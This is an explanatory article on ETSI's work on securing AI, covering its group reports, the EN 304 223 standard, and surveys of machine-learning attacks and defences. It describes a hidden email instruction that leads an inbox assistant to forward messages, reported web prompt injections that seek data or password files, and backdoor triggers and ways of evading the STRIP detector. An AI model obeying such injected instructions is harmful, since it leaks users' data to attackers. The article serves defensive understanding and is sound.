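# ETSI's work on securing artificial intelligence: the group reports and the technical committee that replaced the group

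## How ETSI makes documents and what force each kind has

ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, is a non-profit association that writes technical standards for telecommunications and computing. Its members, who include manufacturers, network operators, government departments, universities and consultancies, draft its documents with support from a secretariat in Sophia Antipolis, in the south of France. In 2019 ETSI set up a temporary group on the security of artificial intelligence, and at the end of 2023 it replaced the group with a permanent committee. The main results so far are a series of reports on how attackers can corrupt, mislead or steal from machine-learning systems, and a European Standard, EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

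EU law recognises three European standards organisations, and only these three can issue a European Standard. CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, covers most of industry; CENELEC covers electrical engineering; and ETSI covers information and communication technology. Where their fields overlap, they coordinate or set up joint committees. The members of CEN and CENELEC are national bodies, one for each country, whereas a company can join ETSI directly and send its own engineers to the meetings. Full members of ETSI are based in wider Europe, and organisations based elsewhere can become associate members. The European Commission, the EU's executive, attends as a counsellor without a vote.

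### Groups and committees

The ETSI Directives contain the rules for ETSI's working bodies. ETSI (2026) issued version 53 on 1 September 2026. The AI group worked under earlier versions, so some details below may have been different then.

An industry specification group is the quick way to start work at ETSI. Four members, or organisations that have applied for membership, ask the Director-General to create one, and the Director-General decides after consulting ETSI's Board. The group lasts for up to two years and can be extended by up to two years at a time. Organisations outside ETSI can take part if they sign an agreement and, in some groups, pay a fee for each meeting. They can contribute and join in debates but cannot vote.

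The group approves its own documents, by consensus if possible. If it votes, approval requires either 71% or a simple majority, whichever the founders chose at the start. During an opening period, only the founders can vote. If a proposal fails, the chair recounts using only the votes of full members, so the European members can approve a text that the wider group rejected.

A technical committee has no end date. The Board approves its creation and its terms of reference, which define its technical field. Full members vote on everything, while associate members vote on most things but not on European Standards and other documents that answer a Commission request, nor on documents meant solely for EU regulatory use. Outsiders may attend only exceptionally, as guests, for three meetings or six months, whichever is shorter. After that they have to join ETSI. A university laboratory that could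 take part in the group by signing an agreement therefore needs ETSI membership to take part in the committee. When work moves from a group to a committee, the Director-General is responsible for encouraging outside participants to join.

The cover of ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2020), one of the group's early reports, has a disclaimer that the text represents the views of the members who took part, and not necessarily those of ETSI's whole membership. EN 304 223 has no such notice. Not everything from a committee has the backing of the whole institute, because a committee approves its own reports and specifications, just as a group does. A text's standing changes when it goes to a vote outside the body that wrote it, and most ETSI documents never do.

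### The kinds of document

On its web page about document types, ETSI sorts them by who adopts them. In its Directives, it also separates purely informative documents from those with "normative provisions", which in practice means requirements.

| Document | Who approves it | Content | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group report (GR) | The industry specification group | Information | None |
| Group specification (GS) | The industry specification group | Requirements | Voluntary; binds a firm only through a contract or a law that refers to it |
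| Technical report (TR) | The technical committee | Information | None |
| Technical specification (TS) | The technical committee | Requirements | Voluntary; binds a firm only through a contract or a law that refers to it |
| European Standard (EN) | National standards organisations, in a weighted vote by country | Requirements | Becomes a national standard and displaces conflicting ones; voluntary for firms |
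| Harmonised standard | National standardisation bodies, in a weighted vote by country, after a Commission request | Requirements | That of a European Standard, plus a presumption of conformity once the EU's Official Journal cites it |

A European Standard can begin as a proposal backed by at least four ETSI members, after which the committee writes a draft. Soon after drafting begins, a "standstill" starts, during which national standards organisations undertake not to start work at home that could prejudice the European text. They then hold a public enquiry and a vote in which each country has one vote, with weights that differ by country. If the vote succeeds, the standard applies in all EU and EFTA countries (EFTA is the trade association of Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland), including any that voted against, and in other countries that voted in favour. By default, the national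 organisations have three months from publication to announce the standard, and six months more to publish or endorse it as their own and withdraw whatever conflicts with it. These obligations fall on the standards organisations, and companies do not have to follow the standard.

In a standardisation request, the Commission asks a European standards organisation to write standards in support of EU law or policy. Member companies still write the drafts, but national standardisation bodies vote three times: within 25 days on whether ETSI should accept the request, then on each work item the responsible committee proposes in reply, and finally on the finished text.

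A harmonised standard is a European Standard made in response to such a request to support EU harmonisation legislation, which sets the same product rules in every member state. These laws usually state general requirements and leave the technical detail to standards. Once the Official Journal cites the standard, a manufacturer that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning the authorities assume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A manufacturer may use another method instead, but then it has to demonstrate compliance in full itself.

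A standard labelled "EN" does not necessarily carry a presumption of conformity. EN 304 223, for example, went through the approval process that ETSI reserves for standards its own members propose.

The earlier group could publish group specifications, which can contain requirements, as well as reports. ETSI's (2023) announcement of the committee could suggest otherwise, because it described the main goal as developing technical specifications. For the purposes of patent policy, ETSI treats a group specification exactly as it treats a technical specification. Each work item in a group names the intended type of document at the outset, and the problem statement of 2020 contains no requirements because the group chose to write a report. A group could not produce a European Standard or work on anything covered by a Commission request, and ETSI gave the second restriction as the reason for the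 change from group to committee.

Document numbers help readers trace a text from one status to the next. Group documents have their own series, as in GR SAI 004, where SAI stands for "securing artificial intelligence". Committee documents share another series, and a specification that later becomes a European Standard keeps its number except for the first digit, as when TS 104 223 became EN 304 223. When a committee revises a report inherited from a closed group, it publishes the revision as a new document, and the old one may stay on ETSI's website unchanged. A search can therefore return two versions of the same report under different numbers, both apparently in force.

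### "Shall" and "should"

ETSI documents include a short notice near the front that lists the verbs with a fixed meaning. "Shall" marks a requirement, which anyone claiming to conform to the document has to meet. "Should" marks a recommendation, which a user can depart from and still conform. ETSI bans "must" except in direct quotation.

In the problem statement, the list begins with "should" and has no "shall", while in EN 304 223 "shall" and "shall not" come first. ETSI's treatment of training data poisoning shows the effect. In 2020 ETSI observed that tampering with a data set can be very hard to detect, since such sets are large and often come from many sources. This is a description, so nobody can comply with it or breach it. In 2025 ETSI addressed the same concern with a requirement that developers who use public data "shall" document how they obtained it, where it came from and how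 the model uses it. Under an accompanying provision (ETSI's word for a numbered statement in a standard), the record "should" include at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time of collection. A developer with no record of where the data came from therefore fails the standard, while one who recorded the source but not the date has only departed from a recommendation.

One provision uses both verbs in a single sentence. A developer that works with an outside provider "shall" carry out a due diligence assessment and "should" make sure that the provider also follows the standard.

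ETSI words its own Directives in the same way. A group "shall not" take on activities that the Commission has mandated, and "should not" deal with issues such as health, safety and the public interest. The weaker "should not" leaves some room for a group working on the security of AI.

### The machine learning behind the reports

Nearly all of this work concerns machine learning, in which a program acquires its behaviour from data instead of from rules written by a programmer. For example, a company that wants to filter its staff's email collects old messages and labels each one as junk or genuine. It then trains a model by running it on these messages repeatedly. After each pass, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, until the answers are accurate enough. The company then deploys the model to sort new messages as they arrive, a stage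 engineers call inference.

ETSI's documents use "inference" in more than one sense. An "inference attack" is any attack on a deployed model, but in "membership inference", an attack described below, the attacker infers something. EN 304 223 gives the word its general meaning, reasoning from known premises to conclusions.

ETSI's problem statement defines confidentiality, integrity and availability, the three properties that security engineers usually check for in a system. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can get at information. For the mail filter, this means that no outsider can read the messages in the training set or copy the model. Integrity means that information and the methods that process it are accurate and complete, so that the filter labels junk mail as junk. Availability means that authorised users can reach the system and use it when they need it. An attack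 can affect more than one of these properties. If it makes the filter wrongly block half of all genuine mail, the filter loses its integrity and, before long, its availability, because nobody can use it.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training. If the company retrains its filter on messages that users have reported, a spammer can open a few hundred accounts and report his own advertisements as genuine mail, so that the next version lets them through.

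A backdoor is narrower and harder to notice. The attacker gets the model to learn that any message containing a certain odd phrase, the trigger, is genuine. The filter works normally on all other mail and passes its tests, but it accepts the attacker's message when the phrase appears. ETSI distinguishes poisoning from backdoors by timing. Poisoning takes place only in training, while a backdoor needs one step in training and another after deployment. Poisoned data is one way to plant a backdoor, but not the only one. A company that builds on somebody else's trained model can inherit a backdoor from it.

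In an evasion attack, the attacker changes a message, perhaps by swapping a few letters or adding harmless text, until the filter misclassifies it. This requires no break-in and does not alter the model or its training. The changes can be too small for a person to see. For example, altering a few pixels of a picture can make an image classifier misidentify the object in it.

Stealing a model requires only the ability to query it. A competitor sends the filter many thousands of messages, records each classification, and trains its own model on the results. The competitor ends up with a near copy without seeing the filter's parameters or original data.

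Data extraction attacks target the information in the training set. The simplest form is membership inference, in which an attacker who has a particular message uses the model's responses to work out whether that message was in the training data. Membership alone can reveal something about the sender, for example if the training set consisted of complaints to a clinic. ETSI has changed its definition of a related attack, model inversion. In 2020 ETSI described it as working back from a prediction to the input that produced it. EN 304 223 instead defines it as inferring sensitive information about the training data from the model's outputs.

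Prompt injection affects language models, which take instructions in ordinary text. Suppose the company now adds an assistant that summarises each employee's inbox. An attacker sends an email containing an instruction, in white type on a white background, to forward the last ten messages to an outside address. The assistant receives its user's request and the attacker's instruction as one stretch of text and may act on both. The injection is indirect when the text arrives inside a document that the model reads on someone's behalf, as it does here, and direct when the attacker types it straight into the model. The problem statement of 2020 does not mention the attack. By 2025 ETSI was listing indirect prompt injection among the risks that set AI apart from ordinary software, though the standard's list of defined terms did not include it.

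## The founding of the group in 2019 and its problem statement of December 2020

On 1 October 2019 ETSI (2019) announced its industry specification group on securing artificial intelligence. The founding members included the telephone companies BT and Telefónica, the equipment maker Huawei, the consultancy Cadzow Communications and the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). ETSI formed the group because it was concerned that autonomous machines may make decisions that harm the people who rely on them, either by design or because somebody intends harm. Security teams usually work in a cycle of identifying risks, protecting against them, detecting attacks and responding. ETSI thought this cycle needed reassessing where a machine acts on its own.

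The group aimed to secure AI from attack, to counter attackers who use AI (in ETSI's phrase, "mitigating against AI"), and to use AI in defence. For a company with an AI mail filter, the first aim covers spammers who try to mislead the filter, the second covers fraudsters who use AI to write more convincing messages, and the third covers the filter itself.

ETSI at first planned three documents: a threat ontology to settle what terms for threats mean, a report on the data supply chain, and a problem statement. At the kick-off meeting in Sophia Antipolis on 23 October, the members adopted the first two and added a study of security testing. They were still discussing the problem statement in December, when ETSI (2019) wrote to the IETF, which sets internet standards, about the new group. In January 2020 the members chose Alex Leadbeater of BT as chair, with Kate Reed of the NCSC and Tieyan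 Li of Huawei as vice chairs. By then the plan again included the problem statement, along with a fifth document, on defences (ETSI, 2020).

ETSI had wanted the problem statement to rank the threats to AI and recommend actions that would set the scope and timetable of the group's later work. The model for the statement was an earlier ETSI document on the security of virtualised networks, in which software on ordinary servers replaces special equipment. By June 2020 the plan was a little looser. Frost, Ben Meriem and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and future directions for ETSI*, wrote of "recommended topics" for the group to consider. The problem statement, published in December 2020 as GR SAI 004, contains no ranking of threats or list of recommendations. The group did identify training as the most critical stage, and it called for standard methods of testing models with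 hostile inputs. When ETSI (2021) publicised the report in January, Leadbeater described it as a comprehensive definition of the challenges.

### What the report covers

ETSI defines artificial intelligence as the ability of a system to handle explicit or implicit representations and procedures to "perform tasks that would be considered intelligent if performed by a human". The group had considered the Association for Computing Machinery's classification, which divides AI into eleven categories with many subcategories, but found it too complicated to serve as a definition. The group admitted that its own definition is very broad, so it limited the report to machine learning.

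The group also left out every security problem that AI shares with other software and hardware, such as the theft of a laptop with training data on it or a password left in the code. This exclusion also applies to the report's central table, which divides the life of a machine-learning system into eight stages and lists the security properties at stake in each.

| Stage | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
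|---|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | No | Yes | No |
| Data curation | No | Yes | No |
| Model design | No | No | No |
| Software build | No | No | No |
| Training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Testing | No | No | Yes |
| Deployment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Upgrades | No | Yes | Yes |

For model design and software build, ETSI's own entry is "generic issues only".

### A road-sign reader, stage by stage

Suppose a carmaker wants a camera system that recognises road signs. In the acquisition stage, it gathers photographs from test cars, a mapping company and the web. Anyone who controls one of these sources can insert false pictures, a danger the group addressed in its later report on data supply. ETSI also calls data "poisoned" when the damage is accidental, as it would be if nearly all the photographs were taken on sunny days.

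Curation means preparing the data. Workers label each picture, and a careless or bribed worker may label stop signs as speed limits. Developers often enlarge a data set by adding altered copies, which can also introduce errors. For example, a mirrored "turn left" sign points right but keeps its old label. The photographs may also show faces and number plates, but ETSI does not list confidentiality for either of these stages, presumably because any photo archive has the same problem.

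The engineers then choose a type of neural network and write the software around it. At this stage, ETSI sees only the problems that any software project has.

Attacks during training can threaten confidentiality, integrity and availability. ETSI describes two ways in which the original photographs could leak. An attacker who knows something about the model's parameters can hide information in bits that the parameters do not use. An attacker without that knowledge can add invented pictures to the training set, with labels that encode pieces of the real data, so that the finished model reveals those pieces when it is given the invented pictures again. An attacker can compromise integrity by planting a backdoor, for instance by training the model to classify a stop sign with a small yellow square on it as a speed limit, or by altering the learning algorithm so that the model misreads a few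 chosen signs but does well on the customer's tests. Enough poisoned data can also destroy availability by making the model useless. ETSI adds a rarer attack, "denial of features", on programs that sort unlabelled data into groups. An attacker who knows which features matter most, such as the outline of a sign, can reverse their weights so that they no longer help the program sort the data.

For testing, the carmaker uses photographs it has held back from training. ETSI lists only availability at this stage, reasoning that a model that fails on unusual inputs does not provide the specified service. Once the car is on the road, however, ETSI counts the same misread sign as a loss of integrity, so the entries in the table are only a rough guide. Test engineers can search for failures with pictures designed to cause them. They can also try to prove that the model behaves correctly, which ETSI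 calls formal verification. They cannot check every possible picture, but they can sometimes calculate how much the output can change when the input changes by a limited amount.

After deployment, the car's owner has physical access to the model and can take the computer apart. A trusted execution environment, a protected area for running code, would make this harder, but ETSI warns that it may be slower than an ordinary processor. Even without opening the computer, the owner can query the model to learn about the training pictures. The best-known threat at this stage is to integrity. ETSI cites a 2018 conference paper by Eykholt and colleagues, which showed that a small change to a traffic sign can completely change how a system reads it.

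The altered road sign illustrates evasion well, but it is not a typical case. An attack on a real sign has to work at different distances and angles and in different light, whereas an attacker who can alter the image file avoids these difficulties. *FRAME* (2025), a framework for assessing the risk of attacks on machine learning, reports that digital attacks succeeded more often than physical ones in every field examined. Even for speech systems, where physical attacks stood out, they made up only 14.5% of the total.

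Finally, the carmaker sends new parameters to its cars. ETSI warns that an attacker could poison these parameters, or that an update could activate a backdoor left over from the original training.

### How much the attacker knows

ETSI sorts attackers by their knowledge of the system. In a full knowledge attack, the attacker knows the inputs, the outputs and the entire internal design. In a partial knowledge attack, the attacker knows the inputs and outputs but has only a limited understanding of the design. In a zero knowledge attack, the attacker knows nothing about the design but still knows the inputs and outputs. The term is unrelated to the zero-knowledge proofs of cryptography. For the road-sign reader, a disloyal engineer at the carmaker would have full knowledge, a rival who has guessed the type of network partial knowledge, and a driver who holds signs up to the camera and watches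 the dashboard zero knowledge.

Most researchers call the two extremes white-box and black-box attacks. *FRAME* reports that about 55% of attacks on image and speech systems were white-box, while about 55% of those on language systems and in cybersecurity were black-box. Keeping a model's design secret therefore gives some protection, but many known attacks do not need that information. The protection can also weaken, because repeated queries reveal something about the model. ETSI cites a team from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics that inferred information about closed models this way in 2018.

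### Poisoning and backdoors

ETSI's list of poisoning attacks does not quite fit its own rule that poisoning happens only in training. The first kind is poisoning of the data set. The second is poisoning of the learning algorithm, which ETSI illustrates with federated learning. In our example, each car would train a model on its own photographs, and the carmaker would combine the models without collecting the photographs. This protects the drivers' privacy, but an attacker who controls some of the cars can influence the combined model. In the third kind, which ETSI calls model poisoning, the attacker replaces the deployed model with another one. This happens after training, and ETSI compares it to a traditional cyberattack on files.

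The distinction between poisoning and backdoors is still useful. A poisoned sign reader makes its mistakes without a trigger, so the carmaker is more likely to notice them in tests or in complaints from drivers.

### Bias, ethics and explainability

Roughly four of the report's 24 pages deal with design problems that ETSI mostly does not regard as security problems, while its list of attack types takes up about one page. The group distinguishes unintended bias from tendencies that the designers want, such as a self-driving car erring on the side of caution. Unintended bias can come from choosing data to fit an assumption, an unrepresentative sample, a few extreme values, or a model that is too simple or too complex for its data. According to ETSI, bias is not necessarily a security issue and may only mean that the system does not do its job.

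ETSI's main example makes this hard to accept as a general rule. In 2016 Microsoft put a chatbot on social media, and within hours internet trolls had manipulated it into posting highly offensive messages. Because the trolls corrupted the system deliberately, the case looks more like an attack than a flaw in a data set.

The group's discussion of ethics covers the use of customers' data for purposes they did not agree to, and whether machines should make decisions about people's lives. It cites medical systems that outperformed specialists, but also a 2018 Korean study in which an AI system's diagnoses matched those of medical experts only half the time. The group concludes that ethical concerns do not directly affect confidentiality, integrity or availability, though they affect whether people trust a system. Explainability, meaning whether people can understand how a system reached a decision,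 is fairly easy to achieve with a decision tree and much harder with a neural network. The group considers it essential for life-critical decisions but says it has more to do with assurance and trust than with security.

### The real cases

ETSI introduces the last chapter as a description of real-world attacks on AI systems, but few of its six cases fit that description. The closest is research on ad-blockers that recognise advertisements by their appearance. In 2019 Tramèr and colleagues described nine classes of attack on such programs and produced misleading examples for eight ad classifiers then on the market.

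The malware case is mostly about a defence. ETSI mentions that malware authors disguise their programs to get past machine-learning detectors, then describes a detector by Millar and colleagues that withstood four disguising techniques in a test on almost 70,000 harmful and harmless programs.

In the other four cases, AI imitates people: deepfakes (images or videos that show one person with another's likeness), a University College London system that writes in a chosen person's handwriting, machine-generated voices, and a chatbot that talks like characters from a television series. These belong to the group's second aim, dealing with AI as the problem. ETSI mentions actual harm, including hoaxes and financial fraud, only for deepfakes. It also raises the possibility that an imitated voice could defeat a login system that recognises speakers, in which case one AI system would be attacking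 another.

### Were practical attacks uncommon?

This choice of cases fits ETSI's description of the field in 2020. ETSI wrote that theoretical attacks had become plentiful, but that practical ones with enough motive and impact were less common because attackers had little to gain. Two months earlier, Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) had reported "a notable increase" in attacks on commercial systems over four years. Both statements can be true, because an increase can start from a very low number. But Microsoft also found that 25 of the 28 businesses it surveyed lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Such firms might well miss an attack, so the shortage of reported cases was weak evidence that attacks were rare.

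More than two years later, another Microsoft team still agreed with ETSI. In *Six Security Considerations for Machine Learning Solutions* (2023), the team called such attacks "not common today" but expected them to become more common.

Later research shows that attacks on real products are possible, but not that criminals carry them out. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), researchers misled a malware detector in actual use by changing a few bytes of a file. They urged their colleagues to stop inventing hypothetical applications to attack and to look for real systems where an attack would do specific harm. This advice suggests that the field has not moved on from the situation ETSI described.

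In 2026 Google directly measured attacks on language models by looking for prompt injections on public websites. The researchers searched saved copies of web pages for known patterns, used the company's Gemini model to classify the intent of suspicious passages, and checked the results by hand. They found many pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away from a site, and efforts to influence search results. SecurityWeek also reported some malicious attacks. A few injections tried to make an AI send out data, and one contained a request for the computer's password file. But according to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, Google saw no significant number of advanced attacks and concluded that attackers were not yet using researchers' 2025 methods at scale. The study did not cover social media, and a search of public pages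 cannot find instructions hidden in private emails.

Attackers have also found easier targets than the model. According to a report by the network company Cisco, summarised in Morris's *Security in 2026*, they often target the components that feed a model information or connect it to other software. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes a case in which attackers exploited a flaw in LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to language models, within 36 hours and targeted databases that held the keys to paid AI services. The attack is practical and has an obvious reward, but the group's report would not cover it because stealing keys from a database is a generic security problem.

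I would put it this way if the question were only about evasion and poisoning: ETSI's claim has aged fairly well.

### Do design and build raise no special problems?

The same report contains reasons to doubt ETSI's other claim, that model design and software build raise no problems specific to machine learning. Carmakers rarely need to train a sign reader from scratch, because their engineers can adapt a network that somebody else has trained. The adapted network can inherit a backdoor, as ETSI describes, and the engineers accept that risk when they choose the original network, which is a design decision. The altered learning algorithm that ETSI describes under training is also software that somebody wrote or installed during the build.

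The table records the damage in training, and ETSI could consistently argue that the damage occurs there. But this placement makes the table a poor guide for deciding when to check things, because the carmaker chooses its starting network and code before training begins.

Model files are harder to classify. Developers share trained models as files, and some common formats can contain code that runs when someone loads the file. An engineer who loads a downloaded model may therefore run an attacker's program on the company's computer. That program is ordinary malware, so ETSI's label "generic" is partly right. A backdoor in the parameters is different, because a reviewer cannot read millions of numbers the way they would read source code.

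It is less clear how often attackers distribute such files. In *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, the security company Trend Micro sorted 6,086 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in AI-related software and assigned 114 of them (1.9%) to the AI supply chain, where it sees a risk of attack through compromised models and malicious packages. The figure counts weaknesses that somebody could exploit and does not measure how many people have done so. ETSI's position has shifted, however. According to arc42's *ETSI EN 304 223*, a summary on a website about software quality, the 2025 standard treats malicious functions hidden inside models as a threat specific to AI.

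### The edition of January 2025

The committee completed TR 104 221, a new edition of the report, on 21 January 2025. ETSI states at the beginning that the new edition "updates and replaces" the 2020 report. The two editions have the same number of pages, and most of the text is the same.

The most important change is that ETSI now describes practical attacks as "increasingly" being observed, especially impersonation and attacks that use generative AI. It cites a forecast by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, that they will grow. Both examples are mainly attacks with AI, so they do not show that attacks on AI have become more common. The committee also left the introduction to the real cases unchanged, so it still describes many attacks as being of academic interest because nobody has a reason to carry them out, even though another chapter reports a growing number of practical attacks.

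The committee also added references to the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. It quotes the Act's definition of an AI system and considers its own definition compatible, provided that the system's tasks can influence physical or virtual environments. It also mentions the Act's requirement to test high-risk systems. In a new passage on hardware, the committee warns that specialised AI chips may tempt people to use AI where it is unsuitable. It now acknowledges that cases of bias like the Microsoft chatbot are hard to isolate as cybersecurity issues and belong to wider problems of security in society.

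The list of stages has grown from eight to nine, with "results" added between deployment and updates. But the table still has eight rows, and the text doesn't explain what could go wrong with the results. Model design and software build still have "generic issues only".

The six real cases are the same, and the committee cites no research paper later than 2020. Generative AI appears once, in the sentence about practical attacks. The committee added nothing on language models or prompt injection, although ChatGPT had been released more than two years earlier. The closest example is still the 2016 chatbot that imitated television characters.

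## The survey of defences, March 2021

The problem statement dealt mainly with attacks. Three months later the group covered defences in ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Mitigation Strategy Report* (2021), or GR SAI 005. "Mitigation" is ETSI's word for a defence. The report has 31 pages and 96 references, nearly all research papers. The group gives most defences a paragraph, often with their known weaknesses, and leaves the choice of defence to the reader.

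According to its change history, the report went through 21 drafts between April 2020 and February 2021. The group added a "gap analysis clause" in October 2020, but the published version doesn't have one, so it covers existing defences without identifying which are missing. ETSI (2021) came closest to listing the gaps in its May 2021 press release, where it called for more research on automatic verification, explainability and techniques against new threats.

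### Five attacks and two kinds of defence

ETSI groups poisoning and backdoors as training attacks, and evasion, model stealing and data extraction as inference attacks. It then divides the defences by whether they change the model. A "model enhancement" defence changes parts of the model, such as its parameters, its number of neurons or the function that training minimises. A "model-agnostic" defence leaves the model unchanged and protects it by other means, for example by checking the inputs. The table gives ETSI's framework with short explanations added. An adversarial example is an input crafted to mislead a model.

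| Attack | Defences that modify the model | Defences that leave the model unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Better data quality; data sanitisation (removing harmful data points); blocking poisoning during training | Output restoration (combining several models to correct the answer) |
| Backdoor | Better data quality; data sanitisation; trigger detection in the training data; model restoration | Trigger detection in inputs; trigger deactivation; backdoor detection |
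| Evasion | Data preprocessing; model hardening; robustness evaluation | Detection of adversarial examples; input restoration; output restoration |
| Model stealing | Intellectual property management, such as watermarks | Query limits; detection of stealing; output obfuscation; fingerprinting |
| Data extraction | Building privacy into the data; private training | Query limits; obfuscated confidence scores |

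The two columns overlap in places. ETSI puts robustness evaluation among the defences that modify the model, although it says in the text that evaluation modifies nothing. It also describes protecting the training data from backdoors under both headings.

The columns matter most when the model can no longer be changed, as with a sign reader in cars that cannot receive updates. In clause 4.2, ETSI says that updating a deployed model is sometimes impossible, and that in such cases "model-enhancement mitigations are the only mitigations possible". But ETSI defines these as the defences that modify the model, so it must have meant model-agnostic ones. Two sentences later it describes a model that keeps learning from its users as a special case in which model enhancement *is* possible after deployment, which would make no sense if the quoted statement were correct. A carmaker that took the quoted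 statement literally would rule out every defence it could still use. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Mitigation Strategy Report* (2024), the new edition numbered TR 104 222, contains the same mistake.

ETSI names model accuracy, mitigation overhead and model robustness as the criteria for judging a defence. It does not define them, but in the usual sense accuracy is how often the model is right on ordinary inputs, overhead is the extra computing a defence needs, and robustness is how well the model resists attack. Improving robustness usually lowers accuracy or adds overhead. ETSI applies the criteria loosely, calling a defence's overhead "significant" or its robustness "quite good". It gives almost no figures and never compares the defences side by side, so readers who want numbers have to go to the original papers.

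### Poisoning: testing each message before training on it

One of the oldest defences in the survey comes from research on spam. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at Berkeley showed how easily an attacker could ruin SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes scores each word by how often it appears in spam and in genuine mail, then combines the scores of the most telling words in a new message. In a "dictionary attack", the spammer sends messages that contain most of the English dictionary. A company that uses the filter correctly labels them as spam and trains on them, so the filter starts to treat ordinary words as signs of spam and blocks genuine mail. In a training set of 10,000 messages, 101 attack messages were enough to make the filter useless to most people. The attack messages were so long that just over 200 of them contained more than six times as many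 words as the original data set.

The team's defence, "reject on negative impact" or RONI, measures how much harm each message does. To test a message, the company draws 20 other messages at random for training and 50 for checking. It trains one small filter on the 20 and another on the same 20 plus the message being tested, then counts how many of the 50 each filter gets wrong. It does this for five random draws and averages the results. If the added message made the filter clearly worse, the company leaves it out of the real training set.

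In the team's experiment, each dictionary message reduced the number of genuine messages that the filter recognised by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A threshold between these two values rejected every attack message and none of the 120 ordinary spam messages. The team called these results preliminary.

RONI failed against a more careful attacker. For example, a contractor who wants to stop a company from seeing a rival's bid could send it spam containing the rival's name, products and staff names, so that the filter learns to distrust those words. When the attacker knew enough about the bid, this kind of attack kept the target message out of the inbox 90% of the time. RONI could not tell the attack messages from ordinary spam, because they are aimed at a future email and may not change how the filter handles the company's existing mail.

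ETSI mainly criticises RONI for its overhead, since the developer has to retrain the model repeatedly. This is practical for a filter that counts words but not for a neural network that takes days to train. ETSI also says that later methods work better. One groups the data by origin and tests a group at a time, on the assumption that if one item from a source is poisoned, the others probably are too. This avoids a lot of retraining but requires trustworthy records of where the data came from. Another, TRIM, gives much better results than RONI but only works for linear regression, a simple statistical method, so it is an odd inclusion in a report about deep learning.

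According to ETSI, developers can easily notice poisoning in testing, without any of these techniques, if the inputs change little over time, the model is rarely retrained, and the test data are plentiful and representative. ETSI also advises them to measure accuracy for each class separately. If stop signs make up 2% of a carmaker's test pictures, a model that misreads every one of them can still score 98% overall. Spam filters and malware scanners are harder to protect because their developers have to keep retraining them on fresh data that attackers help to create.

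### Backdoors: blending the input with other pictures

A backdoored model passes ordinary tests, so *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019), short for "strong intentional perturbation", proposed checking each input as it arrives. The method relies on the attacker wanting a trigger that works on any picture. If the trigger overrides everything else in the picture, it will also override anything the defender adds.

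In an example using handwritten digits, researchers acting as the attacker stamped a small square in the corner of 600 of the 50,000 training images and labelled all 600 as sevens. The trained model read 98.86% of normal digits correctly, so it appeared to work properly, but it read 99.86% of the digits with a square as sevens.

To check a new image, the defender makes many copies and blends each with a different clean image picked at random. A normal 8 blended with a 5, a 3 and a 0 gives the model three confusing pictures, and its answers vary. An 8 with the square in its corner comes out as 7 every time. The defender measures this variation as entropy. For one blended copy,

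H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to digit i. If the model is certain of one digit, H is 0. If it considers all ten equally likely, H is log₂ 10, or about 3.3. The defender averages H over all the copies and flags the image if the average is below a threshold. The threshold comes from clean images. In the team's main tests, they set it so that 1% of clean images would raise a false alarm, and fewer than 1% of images with a trigger then got through.

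STRIP needs no access to the model's parameters, so it suits a company that has bought its model. However, it must run the model many times for each input. ETSI also warns that the assumption behind the method "is not universal", and the assumption fails when the attacker plans for STRIP.

Gao and colleagues reported that STRIP withstood one attempt to manipulate the entropy. A year later, *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) retrained a model with extra terms in its objective that pushed the entropy of triggered images towards that of clean ones. The two became nearly identical, so no threshold could separate them. This slightly reduced the trigger's success rate, from 99.97% to 95.16%, and the model's accuracy on clean images, from 99.12% to 97.36%. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) planted a backdoor by altering the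 network's architecture, and STRIP flagged none of the triggered images. The test used only 20 images from a single class, so it shows that STRIP can fail but not how often.

Other defences in the survey repair the model. In fine-pruning, the developer removes neurons that seem unimportant, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them, and then retrains the model on clean data. In Neural Cleanse, the developer looks, for each class, for the smallest change that would make the model assign any picture to that class. If one class needs a much smaller change than the others, a backdoor probably targets it. ETSI notes that the method fails when triggers vary in size.

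### Evasion: training on the attacker's examples

ETSI treats adversarial training as one of the most prominent defences against evasion. The developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the right answer each time. ETSI explains this in words only, but the research it cites, by Madry and colleagues, states the aim as a formula:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

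Here x is a picture, y its correct label and θ the model's parameters. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker adds a change δ to the picture, and ε limits the size of the change. The inner "max" finds the allowed change that gives the highest loss. E is the average over all pictures. The outer "min" picks the parameters that make the average of this worst-case loss as small as possible.

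Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the developer uses an approximation called projected gradient descent. Suppose the limit is 8 brightness levels out of 255 for each pixel. Starting from a picture of a stop sign, the algorithm works out which way to shift each pixel to increase the loss and takes a small step in that direction. If a pixel has moved more than 8 levels, the algorithm pulls it back to the limit. After perhaps ten rounds, the picture still looks like a stop sign to a person but is about as misleading to the model as the algorithm can make it. The developer updates the model on this picture, labelled "stop", and goes on to the next.

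Training takes roughly eleven times as long as usual with ten rounds of attack for each update. ETSI mentions this overhead and considers the resulting model fairly robust, even against attackers who know about the defence. It suggests this is because projected gradient descent generalises other attack methods and so tends to find the strongest examples. But adversarial training doesn't prove that a model is robust, because even if one attack fails, a better search might still find a misleading picture within the limit.

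### Evasion: a guarantee from random noise

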